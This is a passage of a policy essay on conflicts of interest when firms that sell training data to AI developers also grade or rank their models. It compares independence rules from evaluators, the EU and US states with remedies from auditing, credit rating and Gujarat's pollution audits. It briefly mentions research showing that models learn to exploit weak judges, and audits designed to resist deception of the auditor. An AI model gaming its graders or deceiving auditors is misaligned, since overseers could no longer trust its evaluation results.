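This test suits a dual-role firm better than a list of forbidden ties does, because it can cover data sales even if nobody thought of them when writing the policy. Most reasonable people would trust a grade less if they knew the grader had sold the developer $30 million of training tasks. The weakness is that the organisation with the conflict applies the test to itself. A vendor's managers may sincerely believe that their customers have no effect on their rankings and assume that a reasonable reader would agree.

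METR has much weaker commercial ties to developers than a data vendor does. It is funded by donations, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), but it uses free model access from AI companies for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Adan and colleagues would treat this access as a partial limit on independence. They count an evaluator as fully in control of its resources only if nobody can withdraw them at will during the funded period. By that standard, an evaluator fully controls a charitable grant but only partly controls credits from an AI company.

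Adan and colleagues' framework mainly covers who controls the resources for testing, so it would not be enough to assess a firm that both supplies training data and grades models. A vendor that writes its own test and pays to run it could appear to have full control by those measures. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator's independence from the company under test also matters.

### The September letter on embedded evaluators

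AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated 18 September, contains the clearest rule against the dual role. Under its conditions, no leading AI developer should own an organisation that supplies embedded evaluators. Such an organisation should also do no other "significant commercial business" with those developers, and its pay should not depend on what it finds. More than 100 people signed the letter in a personal capacity, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of Vals AI and Artificial Analysis, two companies that rank models.

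A $30 million data contract is significant commercial business on any ordinary reading, so the hypothetical vendor could not be an embedded evaluator. The wording also covers frontier AI companies in general, which closes the gap for competitors that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1. Mercor and Scale would each be ineligible at any leading developer that buys its data.

The condition on other business protects independence more than the ban on payment for favourable findings does. Suppose a harsh report would raise the chance of losing the $30 million contract by five percentage points. The expected loss would be 0.05 × $30 million, or $1.5 million, more than seven times the grading fee. The vendor would therefore have an incentive to soften its report, even if its fee were fixed in advance and nobody had mentioned the contract.

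The letter is only a recommendation, however, so companies can ignore it. It also applies only to embedded evaluators, so a firm could fail every condition and still publish a ranking. Nor does it define "significant", and a contract worth $100,000 might be trivial for Scale but essential for a small start-up.

### Accenture at Anthropic and Goodfire at OpenAI

On the day the letter came out, Anthropic announced an arrangement that appears not to meet the condition on other business. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the work will be led by Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty's staff will attack the models to find weaknesses, assess whether they behave as intended, and test their safeguards. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work.

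Accenture was already a major Anthropic customer, and Stanciuc reported that it has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture therefore pays the developer for products, whereas a data vendor receives payment from the developer. Accenture would not lose data orders if it criticised Claude, but it has built some of its own work around an Anthropic product and also helps other businesses and governments deploy AI. If its evaluators found a serious flaw in Claude, Accenture might have to explain to its clients and staff why they were using it.

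There are arguments for choosing Accenture. Anthropic points to the firm's knowledge of how businesses use AI, and a large consulting firm is less likely than a small charity to depend on one developer for its survival. A long commitment could also protect the evaluators if Anthropic disliked a report, though an expectation of investing over five years is weaker than a contract that Anthropic cannot end. In the same announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

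The arrangement still differs from the dual role. The announcement describes testing, not the sale of training data, so it gives no reason to think that Claude was trained on Accenture's tests, and the only concern is commercial pressure.

OpenAI named Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, had invested in Goodfire in April 2025, according to Bak-Coleman. If Anthropic still holds that stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could still do the work. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

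Anthropic's stake in Goodfire could make Goodfire too harsh in assessing OpenAI's models, since Anthropic might benefit from a damaging report. OpenAI would also be giving a company partly owned by its competitor a close view of those models. OpenAI chose Goodfire after the investment became public, so it presumably judged these risks acceptable. There is no evidence that the stake has affected Goodfire's work.

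Scale has the same problem, and it is more serious when Scale ranks Meta's competitors, because they cannot opt out of a ranking, whereas OpenAI could have declined to work with Goodfire.

### The European Union's scoring system

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, dangers large enough to affect society as a whole. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter agrees to use qualified independent external evaluators as well as its own staff. It doesn't have to use external evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if a proper search finds nobody suitable.

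The European AI Office, which oversees these rules, is working out what "independent" should mean in practice. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a proposal the office presented to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. Evaluators should be free from the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence". The office wants to score them on both qualifications and independence. The experts suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence, and the office says its current views are open to change.

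Financial influence is broader than the financial control in AEF-1, and a customer that supplies 30% of a firm's revenue plainly has some. The hypothetical vendor should therefore score badly on independence. Whether a bad score would disqualify it depends on how the scores are combined. Suppose one evaluator scores 9 out of 10 for expertise and 3 for independence, while another scores 6 for both. Averaging would rank them equally, but a minimum independence score of 5 would exclude the first. Data vendors would probably benefit from averaging, because they employ many specialists and so would score well on expertise.

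The criterion also refers to the developer whose model is under test, and so might overlook a competitor's stake like Anthropic's in Goodfire.

The AI Office plans another workshop, on embedded evaluations, in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November suggests discussing cooling-off periods, which would make people wait before moving between a developer and an evaluator, and rotation, which would limit how long one person assesses the same company. These measures would address some of Bak-Coleman's complaints about staff, but would not affect a vendor whose data contract continues as its staff change. The call also raises the question of who should grade the evaluators, and gives the AI Office as one possibility. An outside grader would remove the main weakness of METR's test, which is that evaluators judge their own conflicts.

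These requirements apply to evaluations of systemic risk. If a developer hired Scale to test whether its model would help build weapons, Scale's data sales to that developer would matter under the Code. The Code does not govern Scale's public ranking of how well the same model writes software.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess those risks. When a developer releases a new model, it must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, though the law does not require it to use any. A developer could truthfully report that the invented vendor had tested its model without mentioning the $30 million contract.

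New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like the California law, it mainly requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Meeting these requirements would not normally reveal what else an evaluator sells.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Its effect on a dual-role firm will depend on how strictly the state interprets independence. If the auditor only has to be a separate company, the invented vendor would qualify. If the auditor must have no other significant business with the developer, the vendor would have to choose between selling data and doing the audit. The audits cover developers, so a firm that only publishes rankings would not need to meet the independence standard.

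California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). For now, safety claims rest on developers' own tests or on "company-selected vendors", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). A law that requires an audit but lets the developer pick the auditor would increase demand for auditors while still giving them a reason to please the developer.

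"Independence" can also refer to the method of testing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests that outside assessments can add "robust methodological independence" to a developer's own work. An outsider with different tests may well find problems the developer missed, even if it also sells the developer data. But different tests do not remove the commercial tie, so a law or policy that requires independence should specify which kind.

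Some researchers have proposed grading audits by depth, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and AAL-4 is continuous checking designed to withstand attempts to deceive the auditor. A high level would mean that the auditor had been able to verify a great deal. Readers would still need to know whether the auditor had sold the developer any training data, because a data vendor with deep access could audit thoroughly and still have a strong reason to present the results favorably.

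### How each rule would treat the invented vendor

| Rule | Status | Effect on a firm that sells a developer training data and then grades its model |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Voluntary standard | Discloses the data contract under the general clause, though the staff question would miss it |
| METR's conflict test | METR's own policy | Identifies the contract as a conflict if the evaluator applies the test honestly |
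| The Forum's September letter | Recommendation for embedded evaluators | Stops the firm from being an embedded evaluator, but not from publishing rankings |
| EU Code of Practice | Commitment by developers that sign | Could stop the firm from serving as an independent evaluator of systemic risk, depending on the scoring system |
| California's SB 53 | Law in force | Discloses the use of outside evaluators but misses the data contract |
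| New York's RAISE Act | Law from January 2027 | Probably misses the data contract |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Could stop the firm from auditing the developer, depending on how the state interprets independence |
| AI Assurance Levels | Proposal | Grade the depth of an audit, so a separate check on the auditor's other business would be necessary |

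## Ways to separate selling data from grading models

A firm that sells training data to a developer and also grades its models could disclose the sales, separate the two businesses internally, let somebody else choose and pay the grader, or stop doing both for the same developer. Each remedy changes the firm's business more than the one before, but a bigger change does not always prevent more of the ways a score can go wrong.

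| Remedy | Leaked questions | Practice on similar tasks | Shared taste | Commercial pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Not blocked | Not blocked | Not blocked | Slightly reduced |
| Firewall inside the firm | Mostly blocked | Not blocked if the test's format is public | Blocked only if different experts do each job | Partly blocked |
| Outside body picks and pays the grader | Not blocked | Not blocked | Not blocked | Blocked for the grading fee, but not for data sales |
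| Ban on doing both for one customer | Mostly blocked | Mostly blocked | Mostly blocked | Blocked for data sales, but not for ownership |

### Disclosing what each developer bought

Bansal and Maini suggested that evaluators publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" declaring any conflicts of interest. They did not say what it should contain, and a vague one would be nearly useless. For example, US credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay, are covered by Rule 17g-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). An agency may sell other services to a company it rates if it discloses that type of conflict and has written procedures for managing it. A data vendor could meet a rule like this by stating that it sells data to some of the developers it ranks, which Mercor and Surge already state on their websites.

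India required more detail, and outsiders were able to use it. From 2010, Indian regulators made rating agencies disclose their other business with the companies they rated, according to Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2017) used data on these services and payments to show that agencies gave higher ratings to companies that bought other services from them. The working paper of the same title put the difference at 0.3 notches, equivalent to three in ten of these customers moving up one step on the rating scale. The customers also defaulted more often than other companies with the same rating. This suggests that the agencies were too lenient, because the customers would not have defaulted more often if the higher ratings had merely reflected good news the agencies learned through the extra work.

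This is probably the closest measurement in any field of what data vendors might do, because the agencies were selling other services to the companies they graded. Researchers could attempt something similar in AI if vendors recorded what each developer bought, in which subject and format, and when. Suppose a developer buys a vendor's finance tasks in March but no legal tasks. By August, its models have gained 20 points on the vendor's finance test and 8 on an outside finance test. In law, they have gained 10 and 7. The finance purchase is then associated with

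(20 − 8) − (10 − 7) = 9 extra points

This comparison works even if every developer buys something from the vendor, as long as they don't all buy the same things at the same time. But it is noisier than the earlier comparison of two models because it combines eight scores instead of four. If each score again has a standard error of 2 points, the estimate's standard error rises from 4 points to about 5.7, so researchers would need to combine results from many purchases.

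The main drawback of such a record is that orders can reveal developers' confidential plans. A vendor could instead give the record to a trusted outside body that analyzes it and publishes only the results. Rating agencies already do something like this. They must file a list of their 20 largest customers with the SEC, based on revenue from all products, not just ratings, and they can ask the SEC to keep it confidential. The outside body could check an AI vendor's record against the developers' own purchase records, which would expose an omission unless the vendor and developer had agreed to it.

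### A firewall, and custody of the test

A firewall separates the staff, data and pay of two businesses inside one firm. At a data vendor, the people who write and run tests would not sell data, see customers' orders, or earn more when data sales rise. Training staff would have no access to the stored test tasks. A strict firewall would also rule out jobs that cover both training and testing, such as the "Head of Post-Training & Eval Research" that Scale employs.

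In 2014, the SEC banned conflicts between credit rating and sales or marketing, with a possible exemption for small agencies. Some evidence suggests that distance from sales helps. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a 2011 comparison by Griffin and Tang of two teams at one rating agency. An internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the more business-oriented team that rated them, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

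But a firm with a formal firewall can still be biased. Business Standard's *Raters need a Swachh Abhiyan*, an opinion column, reports that all the Indian agencies said they had no conflict of interest because firewalls separated their ratings from their other business. Baghai and Becker's results suggest otherwise, but cannot show whether the firewalls were badly built or whether even good ones fail when the same owners profit from both businesses.

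A firewall does little to stop models from being trained on tasks similar to those in the test. Mercor has published the format of APEX-Agents, so its sales staff or any competitor could copy it without speaking to the test team. If the same lawyers work on both sides of the firewall, their tastes still shape both the training data and the grading. Using different lawyers would help, but the vendor would have to recruit and train two groups of scarce experts. Scale's 60-day rule for Showdown votes is cheaper because it separates the data by time, but the voters' tastes stay the same.

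Outsiders can't see whether staff respect a firewall. An inspector could compare the two sides' lists of experts and check the records of who accessed stored tasks, but informal conversations leave no record.

Giving the test to an outside custodian would be easier to check. The vendor could write 1,000 tasks, and the custodian could pick 300 at random, keep the selection secret, and run the models itself. If a writer later reused ten of the 1,000 ideas in training tasks, on average only three would be in the test. The custodian would also decide when to update the ranking and which versions of each model to include, so customers could not pressure the vendor over those choices. The custodian would need its own staff, computers and security, and many of the unselected tasks would be wasted. The rubrics would also still reflect the vendor's preferences unless somebody else rewrote them.

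### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing who picks and pays an examiner comes from a pollution experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there had been required to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the state regulator. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements.

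The experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat measurements were called back-checks.
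- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The researchers ranked the auditors for the bonus by subtracting the back-check reading from each auditor reading and dividing by the standard deviation of back-checks for that pollutant. They averaged these differences over six water measures and three air measures, then averaged the two results, so an auditor who matched the back-checks exactly scored zero.

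Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old system, without warning their auditors. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors had reported 7% of these plants above the legal limit, but 59% were above it in the back-checks. Auditors had reported 73% of the plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where only 19% of the back-check readings fell. The next table covers all pollutants, using figures calculated from Duflo and colleagues' estimates.

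| System | Auditors' readings within the limit | Back-check readings within the limit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant picks and pays the auditor | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| Random assignment, central pay and back-checks | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by 23.4 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution under the new one, so better auditors choosing to join the new system cannot explain the result.

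Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at those in the old one, or 28% lower according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the estimate, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Honest reports changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator was prepared to act on them. The dirtiest plants cleaned up most, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where the excess was less than half the limit.

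Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so they could not measure each part's effect. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could accept the higher fee and still take a bribe, and without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still bring in clients. They tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

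Gujarat adopted only part of the package. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the regulator introduced random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015, but by 2019 it was still not repeating the auditors' measurements on site. The researchers' reasoning suggests that the permanent system may work less well than the one they tested.

### A pooled fund for grading AI

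*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a similar change for AI. Leading developers would each pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. At mid-2025 spending levels of $19 billion to $100 billion, each would pay about $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them between companies.

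Other evidence also suggests that it matters who pays. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

But a pooled fund removes only the pressure that comes from the grading fee. If it assigned Mercor to grade an OpenAI model, Mercor would still want OpenAI's next order for training tasks. The fund would have to exclude firms that sell data to the developer, because those sales are worth more than the grading fee. It would also have no effect on public rankings that vendors pay for with their own money, unless it commissioned rankings to replace them.

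The fund could copy the back-checks too, by having a second team repeat a random fifth of the results. If a grader had shaded ten results, the chance that the second team would repeat at least one of them is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

An AI back-check would need new questions, however. In Gujarat, a plant could prepare for a scheduled audit by switching on its filters for the day, and an unannounced visit could catch it. A model trained on tasks like the test's keeps its advantage whenever it is tested, so rerunning the same test would only reproduce the inflated score.

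Outsiders could verify the arrangement from the fund's accounts and a public record of the random draws. They should also watch who controls the fund. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, provide the initial funding, so developers that no longer choose their own graders might still press the fund to favour lenient ones.

### Bans in auditing and credit rating

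The US Congress chose a partial ban for company auditors in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned millions in consulting fees from the company and, according to Koivula and Tlaie, ignored signs of fraud. Section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, now part of the US Code's *Audit requirements* (2019), makes it illegal for an auditor to sell certain services to a company while auditing it. The banned services include bookkeeping, designing financial computer systems, valuing assets, actuarial work, internal auditing, management, investment banking and legal work unrelated to the audit. The board that oversees auditors can add others.

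An auditor may still sell services that are not on the banned list, such as tax advice, if the client's audit committee approves them in advance. The committee is made up of directors who take no fees from the company beyond their board pay. It also hires and pays the auditor, so the company's managers no longer make these decisions, although the money still comes from the company.

The SEC applied a narrower ban to credit rating agencies in 2009. An agency may not rate a company or security if the agency has made recommendations about that company or security to the people responsible for it, according to Mondaq's *SEC adopts and proposes reforms relating to credit ratings agencies*. An agency that breaks the rule must withdraw the rating (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2009). Some agencies had advised banks on how to structure a security and then rated the result, which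 the SEC described as "in effect, rating their own work". The SEC thought no agency could manage this conflict, though recommendations can be hard to tell from ordinary feedback (Mondaq, 2009).

Rule 17g-5 also prohibits an agency from issuing a rating at the request of a customer that provided 10% or more of its revenue in the previous year. Google provided 17% of Scale's 2024 revenue, which would have exceeded that limit. Mercor probably has at least one customer above the limit too. Foundation model makers provide about 91% of its revenue, so each could stay below 10% only if there were at least ten of them, all buying similar amounts. But the rule applies only to ratings that the customer requests, so applying it unchanged to AI would leave out most public model rankings.

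### Whether other services made audits worse

Researchers have not clearly shown that selling other services makes audits worse, although higher fees for those services do make people trust the audits less. Mendoza College of Business' *Quality suffers for audit offices that emphasize non-audit services, study shows* describes a Notre Dame study that found some harm. The study used 29,502 observations from 2005 to 2015 to measure how often companies had to correct their published accounts, which suggests the auditor missed an error. Quality seemed to fall once other services provided about a quarter of an audit office's fees from its audit clients. It could suffer even for clients that bought no consulting, so the cause may have been distraction rather than a wish to please a particular client. A ban on selling both services to the same customer would not prevent such distraction.

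Accounting firms that give a client tax advice may audit that client better. *The Effects of Jointly Provided Tax Services and Auditor Size on Restatements* (Notbohm, Paterson and Valencia, 2015) found that firms, especially small ones, learned things from tax work that helped them audit the same clients. It found no evidence that SEC limits on some tax services had changed this relationship. A systematic review, *Determinants and consequences of auditor‐provided tax services*, reports that American research supports this benefit but results from other countries are mixed.

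The Notre Dame data begin three years after Sarbanes-Oxley, and tax advice is still legal, so neither study can show how harmful the banned services were. Bookkeeping is a closer match to selling training data, because an auditor that keeps a client's books must later check its own entries. Similarly, a vendor's tasks shape the abilities it would later grade. The mixed evidence on tax advice is therefore a weak argument for letting data vendors grade their customers.

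### What a ban would mean for data vendors

A full ban would stop a vendor from grading the models of any developer that buys its training data. The ban should also cover past sales, because a model keeps what it learned. The auditing ban, by contrast, applies only to services sold at the same time as the audit. The ban would also have to cover related companies, or a vendor could move its benchmarks into a subsidiary. Meta's stake in Scale would need a separate rule on ownership.

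An inspector could verify a ban on selling data to ranked labs by checking contracts and payments. A firewall is harder to verify because it depends on what people say to one another. But with a ban, the vendor's ranking would lose its most important entries. A Mercor ranking without OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for example, would be of little use. Mercor would in effect be choosing between selling data and ranking models, and it would almost certainly keep the data business.

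A narrower rule, modelled on the one for rating agencies, would stop a vendor from selling training tasks that share its own benchmark's format. Mercor would have to withdraw its 2,620 APEX-Agents training tasks or give up the APEX-Agents ranking, but could keep selling other legal and financial data. This would block the most direct way for models to practise for the benchmark, with much less disruption to the vendor's business. The vendor's taste would still shape both its data and its benchmark, and it would still want to please a large customer. Someone would also have to decide how similar is too similar, for which shared file layouts, tools and rubric templates would be reasonable signs.

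Developers could still buy similar tasks from a competing vendor. Those tasks might inflate their models' scores just as much, but the firm publishing the ranking would not have profited from the sale.

### The case for the dual role

The best argument for letting one firm do both jobs is that making training data teaches the firm how models fail. Surge gets ideas for new tests by watching models struggle with its own tasks. Mercor noticed that models were giving several answers at once and changed how it graded them. Scale's researchers published evidence that models learn to exploit weak judges. A grader with no experience of training might have missed these problems or found them later.

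Banning firms from doing both jobs would not stop the same lawyer from writing training tasks for Mercor and then test tasks for an independent evaluator. The evaluator would need its own rule about experts' recent work, which would shrink an already small supply of experts.

Data sales also pay for rankings that anyone can read for free. If the vendors stopped grading, the public could lose APEX, GDP.pdf and the more than 20 benchmarks on the Scale Labs site, unless others took them over. Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis, Vals AI, METR, universities and government institutes would remain, but some use vendors' work, as Epoch AI does with Surge's GDP.pdf scores.

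Finding the money to replace these tests would probably be easier than finding people who can design a good test in law or medicine and replace it when models master it. At the prices Barber and Denain's interviewees gave for training tasks, 400 new test tasks would cost between $80,000 and $800,000. A single developer's $10 million contribution to a pooled fund could buy at least 5,000 tasks, before the cost of staff and of running the models.

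Vendors barred from grading could still contribute much of their knowledge by writing tests for an outside custodian. Their tests might share the tastes and reuse the ideas behind the training data they sell. That risk may be acceptable when ranking models on office work, because buyers can try the models themselves. A full ban that also covers writing tests makes most sense for safety tests that support a decision to release a model, because users are less likely to notice a mistake in them.

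The supply of graders also affects which of these changes should come first. Gujarat could reassign its auditors because it already had dozens of certified audit firms, and more of them volunteered for the experiment than were needed. Two other Indian states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the same reform but had no such auditors, and 3ie reports that neither changed its system. If AI follows the same pattern, a pooled fund would have to build up a supply of independent graders before a ban took effect.
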